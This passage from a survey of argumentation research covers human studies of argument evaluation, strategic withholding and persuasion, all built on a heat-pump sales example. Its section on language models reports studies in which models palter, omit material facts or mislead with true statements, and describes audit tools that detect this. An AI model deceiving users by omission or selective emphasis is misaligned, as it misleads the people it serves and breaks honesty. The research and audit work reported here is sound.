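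The third group started with general rules, such as that a car will halt if its battery is not working and that nobody can change a battery when the garage is closed. Because these participants knew from the start how A could fail, they should have begun less confident and then recovered fully. Instead, they were more confident than the first group both before the attack and after the defence, and their confidence fell by a similar amount between those two points. The researchers wondered whether the rules had reassured people.

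So the suspended-disbelief explanation did badly in both tests, though neither was decisive. The second experiment had the highest dropout rate, 26%, and people who find a task hard may choose answers closer to the middle of the scale, which would have hidden a real improvement. All three experiments also put A first, so the order may have affected the results.

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues discuss another explanation, that the participants may have had a different graph in mind from the experimenters. B's conclusion is that the battery works, and A's premise is that it doesn't. The experimenters drew one arrow, from B to A. But each statement contradicts the other, so a participant could just as well treat the attack as mutual, and an earlier experiment by Marcos Cramer and Mathieu Guillaume found that some people do. If the attack is mutual, A is only one of several defensible options,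 and a person who lowers their rating of A is following the semantics correctly.

### Larger graphs

Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, designed their arguments to avoid this ambiguity. They asked 61 undergraduates to imagine an island whose inhabitants give conflicting advice about buried treasure. Greg says that Hans is not trustworthy and that treasure is buried in front of the well. Hans says that Irina is not trustworthy and that treasure is buried behind the bridge. Greg's attack on Hans's trustworthiness runs in one direction only, because Hans says nothing against Greg.

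The researchers built twelve graphs this way, each with three to eight arguments, for a total of 60 arguments. Participants also saw a drawing of each graph. They marked every argument as *accept*, *reject* or *undecided*, discussed the arguments in groups of about three, and then gave their individual final answers.

| Semantics | Share of final answers it predicted |
|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5% |
| grounded | 75.0% |
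| preferred | 68.4% |
| random guessing | 33% |

CF2 is a semantics designed for loops. It accepts as many arguments from a loop as it can without accepting two that conflict, then evaluates the arguments that the loop attacks. Suppose three islanders each call the next one a liar, in a circle, and all three call a fourth islander a liar. Under preferred semantics, a person has to stay undecided about all four, whereas under CF2 they may trust any one of the three. Whichever one they trust calls the fourth islander a liar, so they always reject the fourth.

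Grounded semantics and CF2 did about equally well because the students used different strategies. Some followed a simple strategy that grounded semantics predicted very well, and others followed a more demanding one that CF2 mostly predicted. This helps reconcile the island results with the Dubai results, where preferred semantics had done better than grounded semantics. CF2 and preferred semantics agree about Cody, so the Dubai result supports CF2 as much as it supports preferred semantics. Because people's strategies differ, a persuader who knows the whole graph, including its loops, would still have to find out which strategy the listener uses.

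Cramer and van der Torre (2019) later defined another variant of CF2 in *SCF2*, partly to satisfy two new principles and partly because it fitted data of this kind.

About 75% agreement is probably near the most one can expect, because the students had a drawing, one or two partners to talk to, and an explicit instruction to trust every islander unless they had a good reason not to. In an earlier paper, *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren used arguments in plain English and also found that people agreed with the formal theory in most cases.

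### When people supply their own graph

People in a real conversation are not given a drawing of which arguments attack which, so Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, asked people which attacks they saw. Sixty-nine people recruited online read one or both of two dialogues about flu vaccines, which gave 40 responses per dialogue. Each dialogue had five steps. At each step, participants rated their agreement with each statement on a seven-level scale, explained the rating, and said whether each statement was a reason for or against the earlier ones.

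The first dialogue opens with the statement that hospital staff do not need flu shots. The reply is that staff are often exposed to the virus, so it would be good for them to have the shots. Polberg and Hunter intended the reply as an attack, but only 18 of the 40 participants marked it as one. At every later step, at most half of the participants recognised all the intended attacks, and by the last step only 30% did. Inattention probably does not fully explain this, because the researchers had already excluded about half of all entries for failing checks on language, attention or comprehension.

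Most participants noticed that the statements were connected. They disagreed with the researchers, and with each other, about whether one statement counted for or against another, and some said they couldn't tell. They also relied on outside knowledge that they did not always reveal. Some kept their opinion after reading correct information that was new to them. Polberg and Hunter call the study exploratory.

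Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, ran a much larger study, with 1,048 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant saw one set of three arguments and rated the strength of each from 1 to 5. For some the topic was the weather:

- A: "It's not going to rain today."
- B: "But look at all these clouds, it will rain."
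- C: "Those clouds are Cumulus, hence they do not produce rain."

The researchers counted participants as following reinstatement if they rated C at least as strong as A, and A stronger than B. Between 10.3% and 16.5% did so, depending on the group. In the weather group that saw no drawing, the average ratings were 4.14 for C, 3.16 for B and 2.30 for A. On average, then, these participants rated B, which C defeats, as stronger than A, which C defends.

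This result is weaker evidence against reinstatement than it appears, because participants rated the argument's strength rather than their belief. As Petrović and colleagues acknowledge, A is a claim with no reason behind it, so a participant can reasonably call it a weak argument while being quite sure that it won't rain. The Dubai question, about how true the conclusion is, comes closer to measuring belief. Each participant also saw only one example, and the whole questionnaire took 100 seconds on average.

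The comparison between topics is more informative. Other participants read that it doesn't matter whether you drink natural or lab-produced water (A), that natural things are healthier (B), and that the two kinds of water are chemically identical (C). The attacks are the same as in the weather set, but without a drawing, C averaged 3.67 here and 4.14 there, while B averaged 3.32 here and 3.16 there. The difference probably comes from people's liking for natural things, which the graph doesn't represent.

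A drawing of the graph made no difference to how many people followed reinstatement. This was a surprise, because Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic had reported in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, a study of 96 people, that a drawing increased compliance with other principles. Participants in that study had gone through a tutorial first.

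*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026) reports two studies in which graphs again helped people follow several principles, especially people who scored high on cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first answer. A short tutorial also helped, as did having people draw the graph themselves. But seeing a graph did not help with simple reinstatement, which people still found difficult. The paper suggests that participants and researchers have different ideas of what it means to defend an argument. The improvement after a tutorial is evidence that people can learn the rules, but a householder who has not had the tutorial will still judge the salesperson's arguments in their own way.

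### Which argument people say next

Rosenfeld and Kraus (2015), in *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, asked whether a semantics can predict what people will say. They gave 64 Americans and 78 Israeli students six short conversations and had them choose the next line from four options. In one conversation, a husband or wife says "We should buy an SUV", and the other replies that it's too expensive. The participant takes the first speaker's side and can mention:

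- good car loans from a bank
- the high interest on car loans
- the safety of SUVs
- the high taxes on SUVs

Nothing in the graph attacks the last three arguments, so they count as justified. The argument about interest rates attacks the one about the loan, yet the loan argument was the most popular choice, at 37%. Over all six conversations, people chose a justified argument 67.3% of the time, and only 8% of participants did so every time. For comparison, someone choosing at random in the SUV conversation would pick a justified argument 75% of the time.

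Real conversations gave no better results. Rosenfeld and Kraus examined 64 recorded telephone calls about capital punishment and trial by jury, and had 144 students discuss flu vaccination in pairs, using a fixed list of 40 arguments. In the telephone calls, 41% to 43% of the arguments people used were acceptable under one or other of the classical semantics. Acceptable arguments made up 40% of the graph for one topic and 50% for the other, so the semantics predicted which arguments people used no better than chance. The results for the students' conversations were similar.

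These results show what people chose to say, and a person may have good reasons to say something that an opponent could answer. The loan would be the natural move in a dialogue game, because it is the only one of the four options that replies to "it's too expensive", and nobody had mentioned interest rates yet. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues add that people may have read some of the attacks in these examples as mutual, as with the car battery. The study is therefore weak evidence about which arguments people accept, but good evidence that you can't predict what people will say from a list of acceptable arguments.

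Rosenfeld and Kraus then trained a program on people's earlier choices. Given five of a person's choices, it predicted the sixth correctly 72% of the time for the Americans and 78% for the Israelis, compared with 25% for random guessing. The most useful predictor was how close an argument was in the graph to the last thing anyone had said. The graph did help predict choices, but mainly by showing which arguments are about the same point.

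They also built programs that suggested arguments to one person in a live chat, and tried each program in 17 chats. By the researchers' measure, people took up 62% of the suggestions from the program that combined predictions with closeness to the last argument. They took up 11% from the program that offered arguments from the grounded extension, and 10% from the one that made random suggestions.

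### Degrees and probabilities

Partly in response to findings like these, many researchers have replaced *in* and *out* with degrees. Under a *graded* semantics (the literature also says "gradual"), every argument gets a number. One of the simplest is the h-categorizer, which Petrović and colleagues use as an illustration:

strength of an argument = 1 / (1 + the sum of its attackers' strengths)

An argument with no attackers gets 1. In the graph with A, B and C, C therefore gets 1, B gets 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and A gets 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

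| Arguments so far | A under grounded semantics | A under the h-categorizer | Average rating of A in Dubai (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | in | 1 | 5.9 |
| A, B | out | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| A, B, C | in | 0.67 | 5.2 |

The h-categorizer correctly predicts that A recovers only part of what it lost, but it puts the recovery at a third, whereas people restored nearly two thirds. It also does well on the Cody example, in which C and D attack each other. It assigns 0.62 each to C and D, 0.45 to B and 0.69 to A, which is almost the same as the 0.67 that A gets in ordinary reinstatement.

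This scoring method fits the heat pump example less well when the householder adds D, that the test used a new, well-insulated house. C then falls to 0.5, B rises to 0.67, and A falls only from 0.67 to 0.6. Under grounded semantics, adding D defeats A outright. A householder who thinks D discredits the test would presumably not agree that it weakened the salesperson's case so little.

Another graded semantics, from Grossi and Modgil's *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments*, makes acceptability depend on the numbers of attacks and counterattacks. The paper cites the Dubai study to support the principle that, other things being equal, an argument with fewer attackers is better. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues object that the study can't support such a general principle, because it compared the same argument with and without an attacker and never compared two different arguments.

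Many graded methods also need a starting strength for each argument before any attacks count, and it isn't obvious how to set it. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) applies graded semantics to discussions on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. It tries several ways of setting the starting strength, some based on the quality of the argument's content and others on its position in the discussion.

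In the *epistemic* approach to probabilistic argumentation, each argument gets a probability that represents how strongly a person believes it. Conditions limit which combinations of beliefs are reasonable. For example, if B attacks A, a person who believes B (above 0.5) should not also believe A. These conditions allow for a householder whose belief in A falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then returns only to 0.7. Polberg and Hunter found that people conformed to conditions like this much better than to the standard semantics. This is partly because the conditions are weaker, which also means they predict less.

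In the *constellation* approach, the uncertainty is about the graph. Suppose the salesperson thinks there is a 70% chance that the householder will take the cold-weather test as an answer to B, and a 30% chance that they will dismiss it as advertising. The probability that the householder's own graph supports A is then 0.7, because A stands in the first case and B defeats it in the second. This deals directly with the problem that Polberg and Hunter found, although somebody still has to estimate the 70%.

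### Whether people can prove a norm wrong

Grounded semantics is a norm for which arguments to accept, not a prediction of what people will think. A householder who agrees that C defeats B and has no other objection to A, but still rejects it, has not refuted the semantics. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues think that experiments can't refute a norm by themselves either. People are notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities, but hardly anyone takes that as a reason to revise probability theory.

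In *Formal Argumentation and Human Reasoning*, the first report of the Dubai study, Madakkatel, Rahwan and colleagues replied to this kind of objection. They argued that everyday reasoning from incomplete information, unlike mathematical deduction, has no obvious standard of correctness that is independent of what people do, so what people do in ordinary situations partly defines what counts as reasoning well.

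The reply is most convincing where logicians disagree, as they do about loops. They have always appealed to intuitions there, and it is hard to see why one logician's intuition about Cody should count for more than those of 47 people in Dubai. The reply is less convincing in the case of the householder, who has granted every step and owes the salesperson a reason. Prakken takes a position in between, which Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues adopt. On this view, a norm should use concepts that come naturally to people and not be too hard to follow, but people may still break it. The finding that people think in degrees is then a reason to develop norms with degrees, though philosophers still have to work out which of those norms are right.

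So the objection holds when the aim is to judge somebody's reasoning, though the judge still needs to know which graph the person had in mind. A drop in confidence after an answered objection may also be reasonable. A householder who had never heard of heat pumps failing in the cold learns from B that people have worried about it, and still knows this after C answers B.

The objection fails when the aim is to predict how a listener will respond. If nine people in ten don't accept an argument again after it has been defended, a persuader who assumes that they do will be wrong about those nine, even if the norm is a good one.

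Some recent work on graded semantics aims to correct people's judgements of arguments, and some aims to describe them. *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025) asks people how acceptable they find each argument, then adjusts the answers to satisfy desirable principles, with several strategies for "correcting irrationality". That may suit a tool that helps people decide, but in a model of a listener it would remove the departures from the norm that a persuader needs to know about. *GRASP* (2026), a method for ranking arguments in a graph, is explicitly described as not modelling truth, persuasion or human preference. *Have You Been Convinced?* uses similar mathematics to detect persuasion, so the standard is how people in the discussions actually responded, whether or not they reasoned well.

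## Arguments that are withheld

The grounded game does not account for arguments that nobody mentions, and both people in the kitchen have an argument they might withhold. The salesperson has read the test report and knows D, that the test used a new, well-insulated house. The householder knows E, that they are moving out next year.

| Arguments in the graph | Grounded extension | Status of A |
|---|---|---|
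| A, B, C (what they say aloud) | {A, C} | in |
| A, B, C, D (adding what the salesperson knows) | {B, D} | out |
| A, B, C, E (adding what the householder knows) | {C, E} | out |
| all five | {B, D, E} | out |

The salesperson wins the spoken conversation whichever argument is missing, but the householder's state of mind afterwards depends on which one it is. If only D is missing, the householder's own graph matches the dialogue's. They may sincerely come to believe that the pump will cut their bills, and the win is a good guide to that belief, but they will lose it if a neighbour mentions where the test took place. If the householder holds back E, they can concede every step and still have no intention of buying.

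The salesperson has an obvious reason to hide D, since D loses the argument. The householder's reasons for hiding E have little to do with winning. The householder may not have told their employer about the move, or may expect the salesperson to have an answer ready ("it will add to the value of the house") and not want to hear it.

### When hiding an argument pays

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good result. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) applies it to argument graphs. In its model, each player privately holds some arguments, and all players simultaneously reveal as many of their own as they like. A judge then accepts the grounded extension of everything revealed. The rules are *strategy-proof* if each player does best by revealing all their arguments, whatever the others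 reveal.

These rules are not strategy-proof in general, as the heat-pump graph shows. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé use a four-argument chain of the same shape in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*. Suppose the salesperson holds A and D, a visiting engineer holds C, and the householder holds B. If everyone reveals everything, D defeats C, B stands, and A falls. But C defeats B and A stands if the salesperson withholds D.

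An argument that reaches another through an odd number of attacks potentially counts against it, and one that reaches it through an even number defends it. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé assume that each player cares about one *focal* argument, which for the salesperson is A. They prove that nobody gains by hiding anything if no player holds an argument that attacks their own focal argument, either directly or through a longer odd chain of attacks. The salesperson fails this condition because they hold D, which is three attacks away from A.

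The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the salesperson could also say that the temperature in this town never falls below minus 5, and nobody had an answer to that. B would then be defeated whether or not C survived, so the salesperson could admit D without losing the argument. This is fairly hopeful for honest persuaders, since those with a second good answer can be open about the weakness of the first.

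The players in Rahwan and Larson's original paper had a different aim, to get as many of their own arguments accepted as possible. This suits a politician who loses face whenever an audience rejects something they said. Players with this aim have no reason to hide arguments if no player holds an argument that attacks another of their own, directly or through a chain with an odd number of attacks. Rahwan and Larson also state the converse, but they prove it from a single graph, which shows only that hiding sometimes helps when the condition fails.

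Both papers assume at first that players can hide arguments but cannot invent them, because a verifier would catch invented arguments and throw them out, as a court discredits a witness who commits perjury. Rahwan and Larson consider hiding the more insidious of the two because it is "almost impossible to detect in practice". When the later paper drops the verifier, it must also assume that no argument outside a player's own set would defend their focal argument, so that inventing one would not help. A salesperson with no test report would fail this condition, because inventing C would help them defend their focal argument.

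An ordinary sales conversation seems unlikely to meet both conditions. Even if it did, strategy-proof rules would only remove the players' reasons for hiding arguments in order to win. A householder who wanted to defeat A would say E at once, because it is their best argument. The householder keeps quiet because they don't care about the verdict, so rules that make honesty the best way to win give them no reason to speak.

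### Dishonest arguments and how they come to light

Theorists of dishonest dialogue distinguish between lying (saying something the speaker believes to be false), bullshitting (saying something with no idea whether it is true), and withholding an argument. In *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (2012), Sakama models debates in which a player may use false or inaccurate arguments as a tactic, and considers how the opponent could detect them. In Sakama's *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (2013), each player starts with a private argument graph and revises it when the opponent says something new. A false argument can therefore have the same effect as a true one until the opponent detects it.

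In a cross-examination that Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues reproduce in *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013), the accused gives the prosecutor the information needed to refute the accused's earlier claim. The prosecutor says that the police found the accused's ID card near the scene of a murder, and the accused replies that someone had stolen it. Later, the accused claims to have been at "facility A" at the time, nowhere near the victim. But nobody can enter facility A without an ID card, so the alibi contradicts the claim that the card was stolen. The prosecutor couldn't have made this argument before the accused mentioned facility A.

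An omission is harder to catch in this way, because it gives the opponent nothing to compare with the speaker's other statements. A salesperson who claims that the test took place in a draughty cottage may later contradict themselves, and so is much more likely to be caught than one who never mentions the house.

### The cost of choosing what to say

Governatori and colleagues point out that if both players knew everything, each could work out the result and the game would take one move. When players have private knowledge, each has to decide which arguments to use, and neither saying as little as possible nor saying everything is a safe policy. Two small cases, adapted from theirs to the heat pump, show why.

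One example is again the electric backup heater. If the salesperson argues only that the pump is efficient, the householder has nothing to attack, but also mentioning the heater gives them a premise for objecting that the pump may not cut the bills.

In the other, the householder can argue that old houses are draughty and that a pump in a draughty house is expensive to run. A salesperson who mentions only efficiency now fails, because there is a reason on each side and the rules favour neither. If the salesperson adds that the house has new windows and so probably isn't draughty, the householder can no longer establish that it is, and the salesperson wins.

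A player with *n* private arguments has 2ⁿ possible selections, which is 64 for six arguments and more than a billion for thirty. Governatori and colleagues prove that deciding whether some selection will succeed at a given turn is NP-complete. A player can therefore check a proposed selection quickly, but no known method for finding a successful one stays fast in every case as the number of arguments grows. The result holds even though working out what follows from a given set of arguments is easy in the logic they use.

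The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prevent a salesperson from choosing well among six arguments. It matters more for software that draws on hundreds of arguments, where designers have to settle for a good enough selection.

### Planning for a listener whose arguments are unknown

A persuader usually doesn't know which arguments the listener has. Black and Hunter (2015), in *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues*, study this problem in a very simple conversation. The persuader opens with a topic and then states one belief at a time. After each statement, the listener either accepts the topic, which ends the conversation, or passes. The persuader can also give up.

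The listener never states an argument in this game. They judge the topic using everything they privately know and everything the persuader has told them. A householder who was moving out would keep passing, so E would affect the outcome even if unspoken, unlike in the grounded game. A win here is therefore much closer to a change of mind. However, this depends on Black and Hunter's assumptions that the listener believes whatever the persuader states and reports honestly whether they are convinced.

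The persuader's opponent model is a list of the sets of beliefs that the listener might hold. Black and Hunter compare three ways of using it:

- An *exhaustive* persuader ignores the model and carries on until there is nothing left to say.
- A *basic* persuader adds each new statement to every set on the list, and gives up when no set leaves any hope of success.
- A *smart* persuader does the same, but also strikes out any set under which the listener should already have been convinced.

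Suppose the salesperson thinks the householder either worries only about the cold, or worries about the cold and is also moving out. In fact, the householder is staying but worries about both the cold and noise. The salesperson mentions the cold-weather test, and the householder passes. A smart salesperson reasons that someone who worried only about the cold would have accepted by now, so this householder must be moving and nothing will help, and leaves. A basic salesperson hasn't ruled out that the householder worries only about the cold, goes on to say that the pump is quieter than a fridge, and makes the sale.

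The outcome in the salesperson's case depends on the list being wrong. Black and Hunter prove that if the listener's real beliefs are on the list, all three persuaders succeed or fail together when they state their beliefs in the same order. The smart persuader only wastes less time on hopeless cases. If the real beliefs are missing, the exhaustive persuader can succeed where the others fail, and the basic persuader can succeed where the smart one fails, but never the reverse. An error in the model does more harm when the persuader draws more conclusions from the listener's behaviour.

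This comparison ignores the listener's patience. If a salesperson goes through every argument, a real householder may ask them to leave long before the remark about the fridge, or say "yes, fine" to get rid of them. These rules would count that "yes" as a success.

Black and Hunter take the order of the statements as given. Finding the best order takes a lot of computation. According to Murphy, Black and Luck, in *A Heuristic Strategy for Persuasion*, nobody had shown that the methods for computing an optimal strategy could handle more than ten arguments. The method in their paper needs no model of the listener. It scores each argument by its distance from the topic, on the grounds that a distant argument affects the topic only if the listener also knows all the arguments in between. An argument that is *d* attacks away from the topic scores 1/2ᵈ if *d* is even and −1/2ᵈ if odd. If an argument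 reaches the topic by several paths, its score is the sum of the scores for each path.

In the heat-pump graph, one path leads to A from D through C and B, and another leads to A from E. A belongs to both paths, so it scores 1 + 1 = 2. C scores 1/4, D scores −1/8, and B and E both score −1/2. A persuader who knows A, C and D would state them in that order. Under this method, the persuader doesn't give up while any arguments remain, so D is eventually disclosed, but only to a listener whom A and C haven't convinced.

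Murphy and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated graphs with simulated listeners. With eight arguments, it succeeded more often than a persuader who chose at random. Both did better when a larger share of the possible sets of arguments supported the topic. The success rate fell slightly as the graphs grew, while the computing time rose from under 0.1 seconds for ten arguments to 0.77 seconds for fifty. Random choice is a weak baseline, and the simulated listeners, unlike people, applied preferred semantics without error. The results show that a quick rule can exploit the shape of a graph, but not whether it would help to persuade people.

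### What a suspicious listener makes of silence

All these listeners take what they hear at face value. A more suspicious householder might wonder why the salesperson never mentioned where the test took place. The economist Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of suspicion in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), with a model of a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it but cannot lie.

Suppose an independent laboratory grades heat pumps from 1 to 5 for cold weather, and the five grades are equally common. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show their grade. Once they do, silence means a grade of 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so sellers with a 3 have a reason to disclose theirs. Silence then means a 1 or a 2, and sellers with a 2 disclose as well. In the end, only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain from disclosure,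 and buyers correctly assume that a silent seller has the lowest grade.

So a sceptical listener can stop a seller from gaining by hiding information, without any rule that forbids it. But this assumes that the seller has the information, the buyer knows this, proof costs nothing, and the buyer works through the reasoning. Relaxing just one of these assumptions changes the result. If half of all sellers have never seen a grade, a silent seller may not have one to report. Buyers should then treat silence as a grade of about 2.6, and sellers who know their grade is 1 or 2 can hide among those who don't know theirs.

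D is difficult for a more basic reason. The householder can be suspicious about a missing grade only if they know that pumps get grades. Someone who has never thought about the house in which a manufacturer tests a pump will not notice that the salesperson didn't mention it.

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that a persuader can do well without hiding anything. In their example, a prosecutor wants to convict as many defendants as possible, and 30 in every 100 are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge would acquit everybody if there were no investigation, and would convict 30 if the investigation always revealed the truth. The prosecutor instead chooses an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones, so the judge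 convicts 60.

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, so the judge convicts. This leads to convictions in 60% of cases, although everybody in the courtroom knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, sees every result, and updates their beliefs correctly. Averaged over all 100 cases, their estimate of the chance of guilt is still 30%. They also get 70 verdicts right, as many as if they had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so the investigation benefits only the prosecutor.

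This depends on the prosecutor committing to the design in advance and reporting the result, whatever it is. Having only two options for the judge also helps, because a small change in belief at the right point changes the verdict, and any further change has no effect on it.

A manufacturer that tests its pumps in a new house, where the test is easy, is in a similar position. If it says so on the front of its brochure, it hides nothing, and a careful householder will give the test less weight. But if passing an easy test is still just enough to justify buying, the manufacturer will sell more pumps than it would after a demanding test.

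### Whether people notice a one-sided case

Milgrom's buyers and Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge are alert to what they haven't seen, but most readers are probably less so. In *Differential Bias*, Palomino, Potthast and colleagues (2022) collected 720 judgements from paid online workers about pairs of short texts on topics such as tidal energy. Each text contained four arguments, for or against, and the workers had to decide which text was more one-sided or whether the two were equally one-sided. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

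| Help given | Accuracy, hardest version first | Accuracy after training, easiest version first |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| workers first say which text has more arguments for and which has more against | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| workers first label every argument, and a colour marks each label | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Unaided workers did little better than chance. Even when one text was perfectly balanced and the other had all four arguments on the same side, they were right only about half the time. Their education made no difference. Workers who were good at telling whether a single argument was for or against did much better, which suggests that part of the difficulty is in reading the arguments rather than comparing the totals.

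The improvement after training is encouraging but a little hard to interpret. The trained workers had to pass a test in labelling arguments before they could start, so they may have been more able from the start. They also answered the easy version before the hard one. The researchers assembled the texts from separate arguments in random order, which a skilled writer would not do.

A householder usually has a harder task than these workers because there is no second text to compare. The householder might not mind a one-sided text either, since Palomino and colleagues cite research in which customers typically found one-sided product reviews more helpful than two-sided ones. Counting arguments would not reveal D, because a brochure could list two advantages and two drawbacks and still omit the only drawback that matters in an old house.

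### Selective truth from language models

A language model can leave things out too. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies deception by such models, distinguishes between *fabrication* (producing false content), *omission*, and *pragmatic distortion* (misleading with technically true statements through framing or selective emphasis). Leaving out D is an omission. Answering "will it work in this house?" with "it passed at minus 25" comes closer to distortion, because it invites the householder to assume that the test applies to their house. People who study human deception call this *paltering*.

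Training can encourage paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested small Llama models as shopping assistants before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. The assistant had full or partial information about each product, while the customer could see only the price. The training raised customer satisfaction, but it also raised paltering by 57.8% and made it more harmful. Before training, a paltering answer was associated with a loss of 0.49 on the researchers' measure of how well the customer's choice turned out. After training, the loss was 0.89 for paltering and 0.53 for an unsupported claim.

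The increases were much smaller on two other sets of tasks: 7.9% across a hundred kinds of assistant and 4.1% on political questions. The shopping task may be close to a worst case, since the training rewarded immediate satisfaction and the customer had no way to check the claims. These models are also tiny by the standards of late 2026, but the incentive does not depend on their size. A customer who hears only a product's good points is pleased and gives a high rating, then discovers the drawbacks later. Larger models of the period also palter more when they have a conflict of interest. When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to serve both the user and a company, its rate of paltering rose by 9.7%.

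*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an adviser told to defend a particular answer. The adviser was a language model or, in some conversations in the last experiment, another participant. The models made true but misleading statements in 37% of their conversations, and the human advisers did so in 25% of theirs. The models' rate was 68% when they defended a wrong answer and 5% when they defended a right one.

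The researchers had wondered whether advisers would mislead using only true statements, but only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained a misleading statement but no false one. This may be because the questions had definite answers, so an adviser arguing for a wrong answer soon ran out of true statements to support it. There are many true things to say both for and against buying a heat pump, so a persuader on that question could probably get much further without saying anything false.

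The odds that the model persuaded the listener were about one and a half times as high when it had made a misleading statement, even after the researchers accounted for its other tactics. They found no such link when they looked only at the model's opening message, so it is unclear whether the misleading statements caused the persuasion. The measurement is also unreliable, because two human raters agreed less often about misleading statements than about any other feature of the conversations. Liang and colleagues had the same difficulty, as people who judged their models' answers for paltering and similar faults agreed only slightly more than would be expected by chance.

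An auditor with a list of the facts a model was given can be more precise. *DECOR* (2026) compares those facts with the model's response and checks whether the model omitted or buried a fact, distorted it, changed the subject, or obscured it with jargon or hedging. These four categories come from Information Manipulation Theory, an account of how people deceive each other. Given the full test report, this kind of audit could find that a sales assistant had left out the house.

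The auditor still has to decide which omissions count, since every answer leaves out almost everything the model knows. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test for models that carry out tasks with software tools, treats silence as concealment only if it concerns a material fact that the model demonstrably knew, and it requires the auditor to consider the context of the reply. A model that imports eight files out of ten and reports the two failures has not deceived anyone, but it may have done so if it leaves out a failure it knows about. By that standard, an assistant that has read the report and is told that the householder's home is old and draughty conceals something if it cites the test without mentioning where it took place. If the assistant has seen only the brochure, which doesn't give the location, it conceals nothing, although the householder is left with the same false impression.

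## Biases in how listeners perceive arguments

The householder says that heat pumps fail in severe cold (B), and the salesperson mentions the test at minus 25 degrees (C). The householder doesn't dispute the test, but sees it as the kind of thing manufacturers put in brochures rather than as an answer to B. Both people could repeat all three arguments, and neither is hiding anything, but only the salesperson has a graph in mind in which C attacks B.

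| Graph | Attacks | Grounded extension | Status of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| the salesperson's | C on B, B on A | {A, C} | in |
| the householder's | B on A | {B, C} | out |

In the householder's graph, C is accepted because nothing attacks it, but it has no effect on B. The salesperson wins the formal game, but the householder has applied the same semantics correctly and rejected A.

Gaps like this are one reason Polberg and Hunter think a model of how people argue must allow for uncertainty about which attacks they see. Bias makes the gaps harder for a persuader to deal with, because people then tend to miss the links that would change their minds. If they missed links at random, the persuader could explain the point again.

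### Values that block an attack

In Trevor Bench-Capon's *value-based frameworks*, each argument promotes a value, such as saving money or staying warm, and each audience ranks the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's. Suppose the householder's sister objects that the outdoor unit will spoil the front of the house. A householder who ranks savings above looks can agree with her and still buy, because the attack fails. One who ranks looks at least as high as savings has to reject A, unless another argument defeats the objection.

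An argument is *objectively acceptable* if every audience has to accept it, whatever its ranking. Any argument that nothing attacks is objectively acceptable.

Values don't explain the householder's missing link, though. B and C both promote the same value, warmth, so neither can outrank the other, and C defeats B for every audience. If the householder cared more about money than warmth, that ranking could remove the link from B to A, but this would help the salesperson.

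*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people’s assessment of argument strength* reports four experiments with students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina. The first two, with 64 and 62 students, used a story about Martina, a diabetic who has lost her insulin and enters the house of an acquaintance, Carla, to take some of hers. The students judged four arguments:

1. Martina may do this, because her life depends on it.
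2. She may not, because it infringes Carla's property.
3. She may, if she replaces the insulin afterwards.
4. She need not replace it, because she could take it to save her life even if she were too poor to pay.

In Bench-Capon's diagram, each argument attacks the one before it. Nothing attacks the fourth, so every audience should accept it, but only 1% of students accepted it in the first experiment and 4% in the second. This is probably partly because they had arguments of their own. When students in the second experiment were invited to add a missing argument, 19 wrote something, and 11 of those opposed the fourth argument or its conclusion. One pointed out that Carla might run out of insulin too.

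The third experiment gave 56 students a simpler case. One argument was that a court should convict X because the evidence shows X's guilt, and the other was that the evidence is illegal and so can't count. Most students (70%) saw the second as an attack on the first, and 18% saw an attack in the other direction. If the attack runs only from the second to the first, every audience should accept the second argument, but 45% of students accepted only the first, 27% only the second, and 14% both. Nine students linked the arguments to the expected values and ranked evidence above legality. For them the attack should have failed and both arguments should have been acceptable, but eight of the nine accepted only the first, so they seem to have rejected the second argument itself as well as its attack on the first.

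The researchers compared three ways of predicting which arguments each student would accept. The third ignores attacks between arguments and assumes that people accept any argument that promotes the value they prefer.

| Experiment | Attacks and values | Attacks alone | Values alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% | 66.4% | 71.9% |
| 2 | 69.4% | 68.5% | 62.9% |
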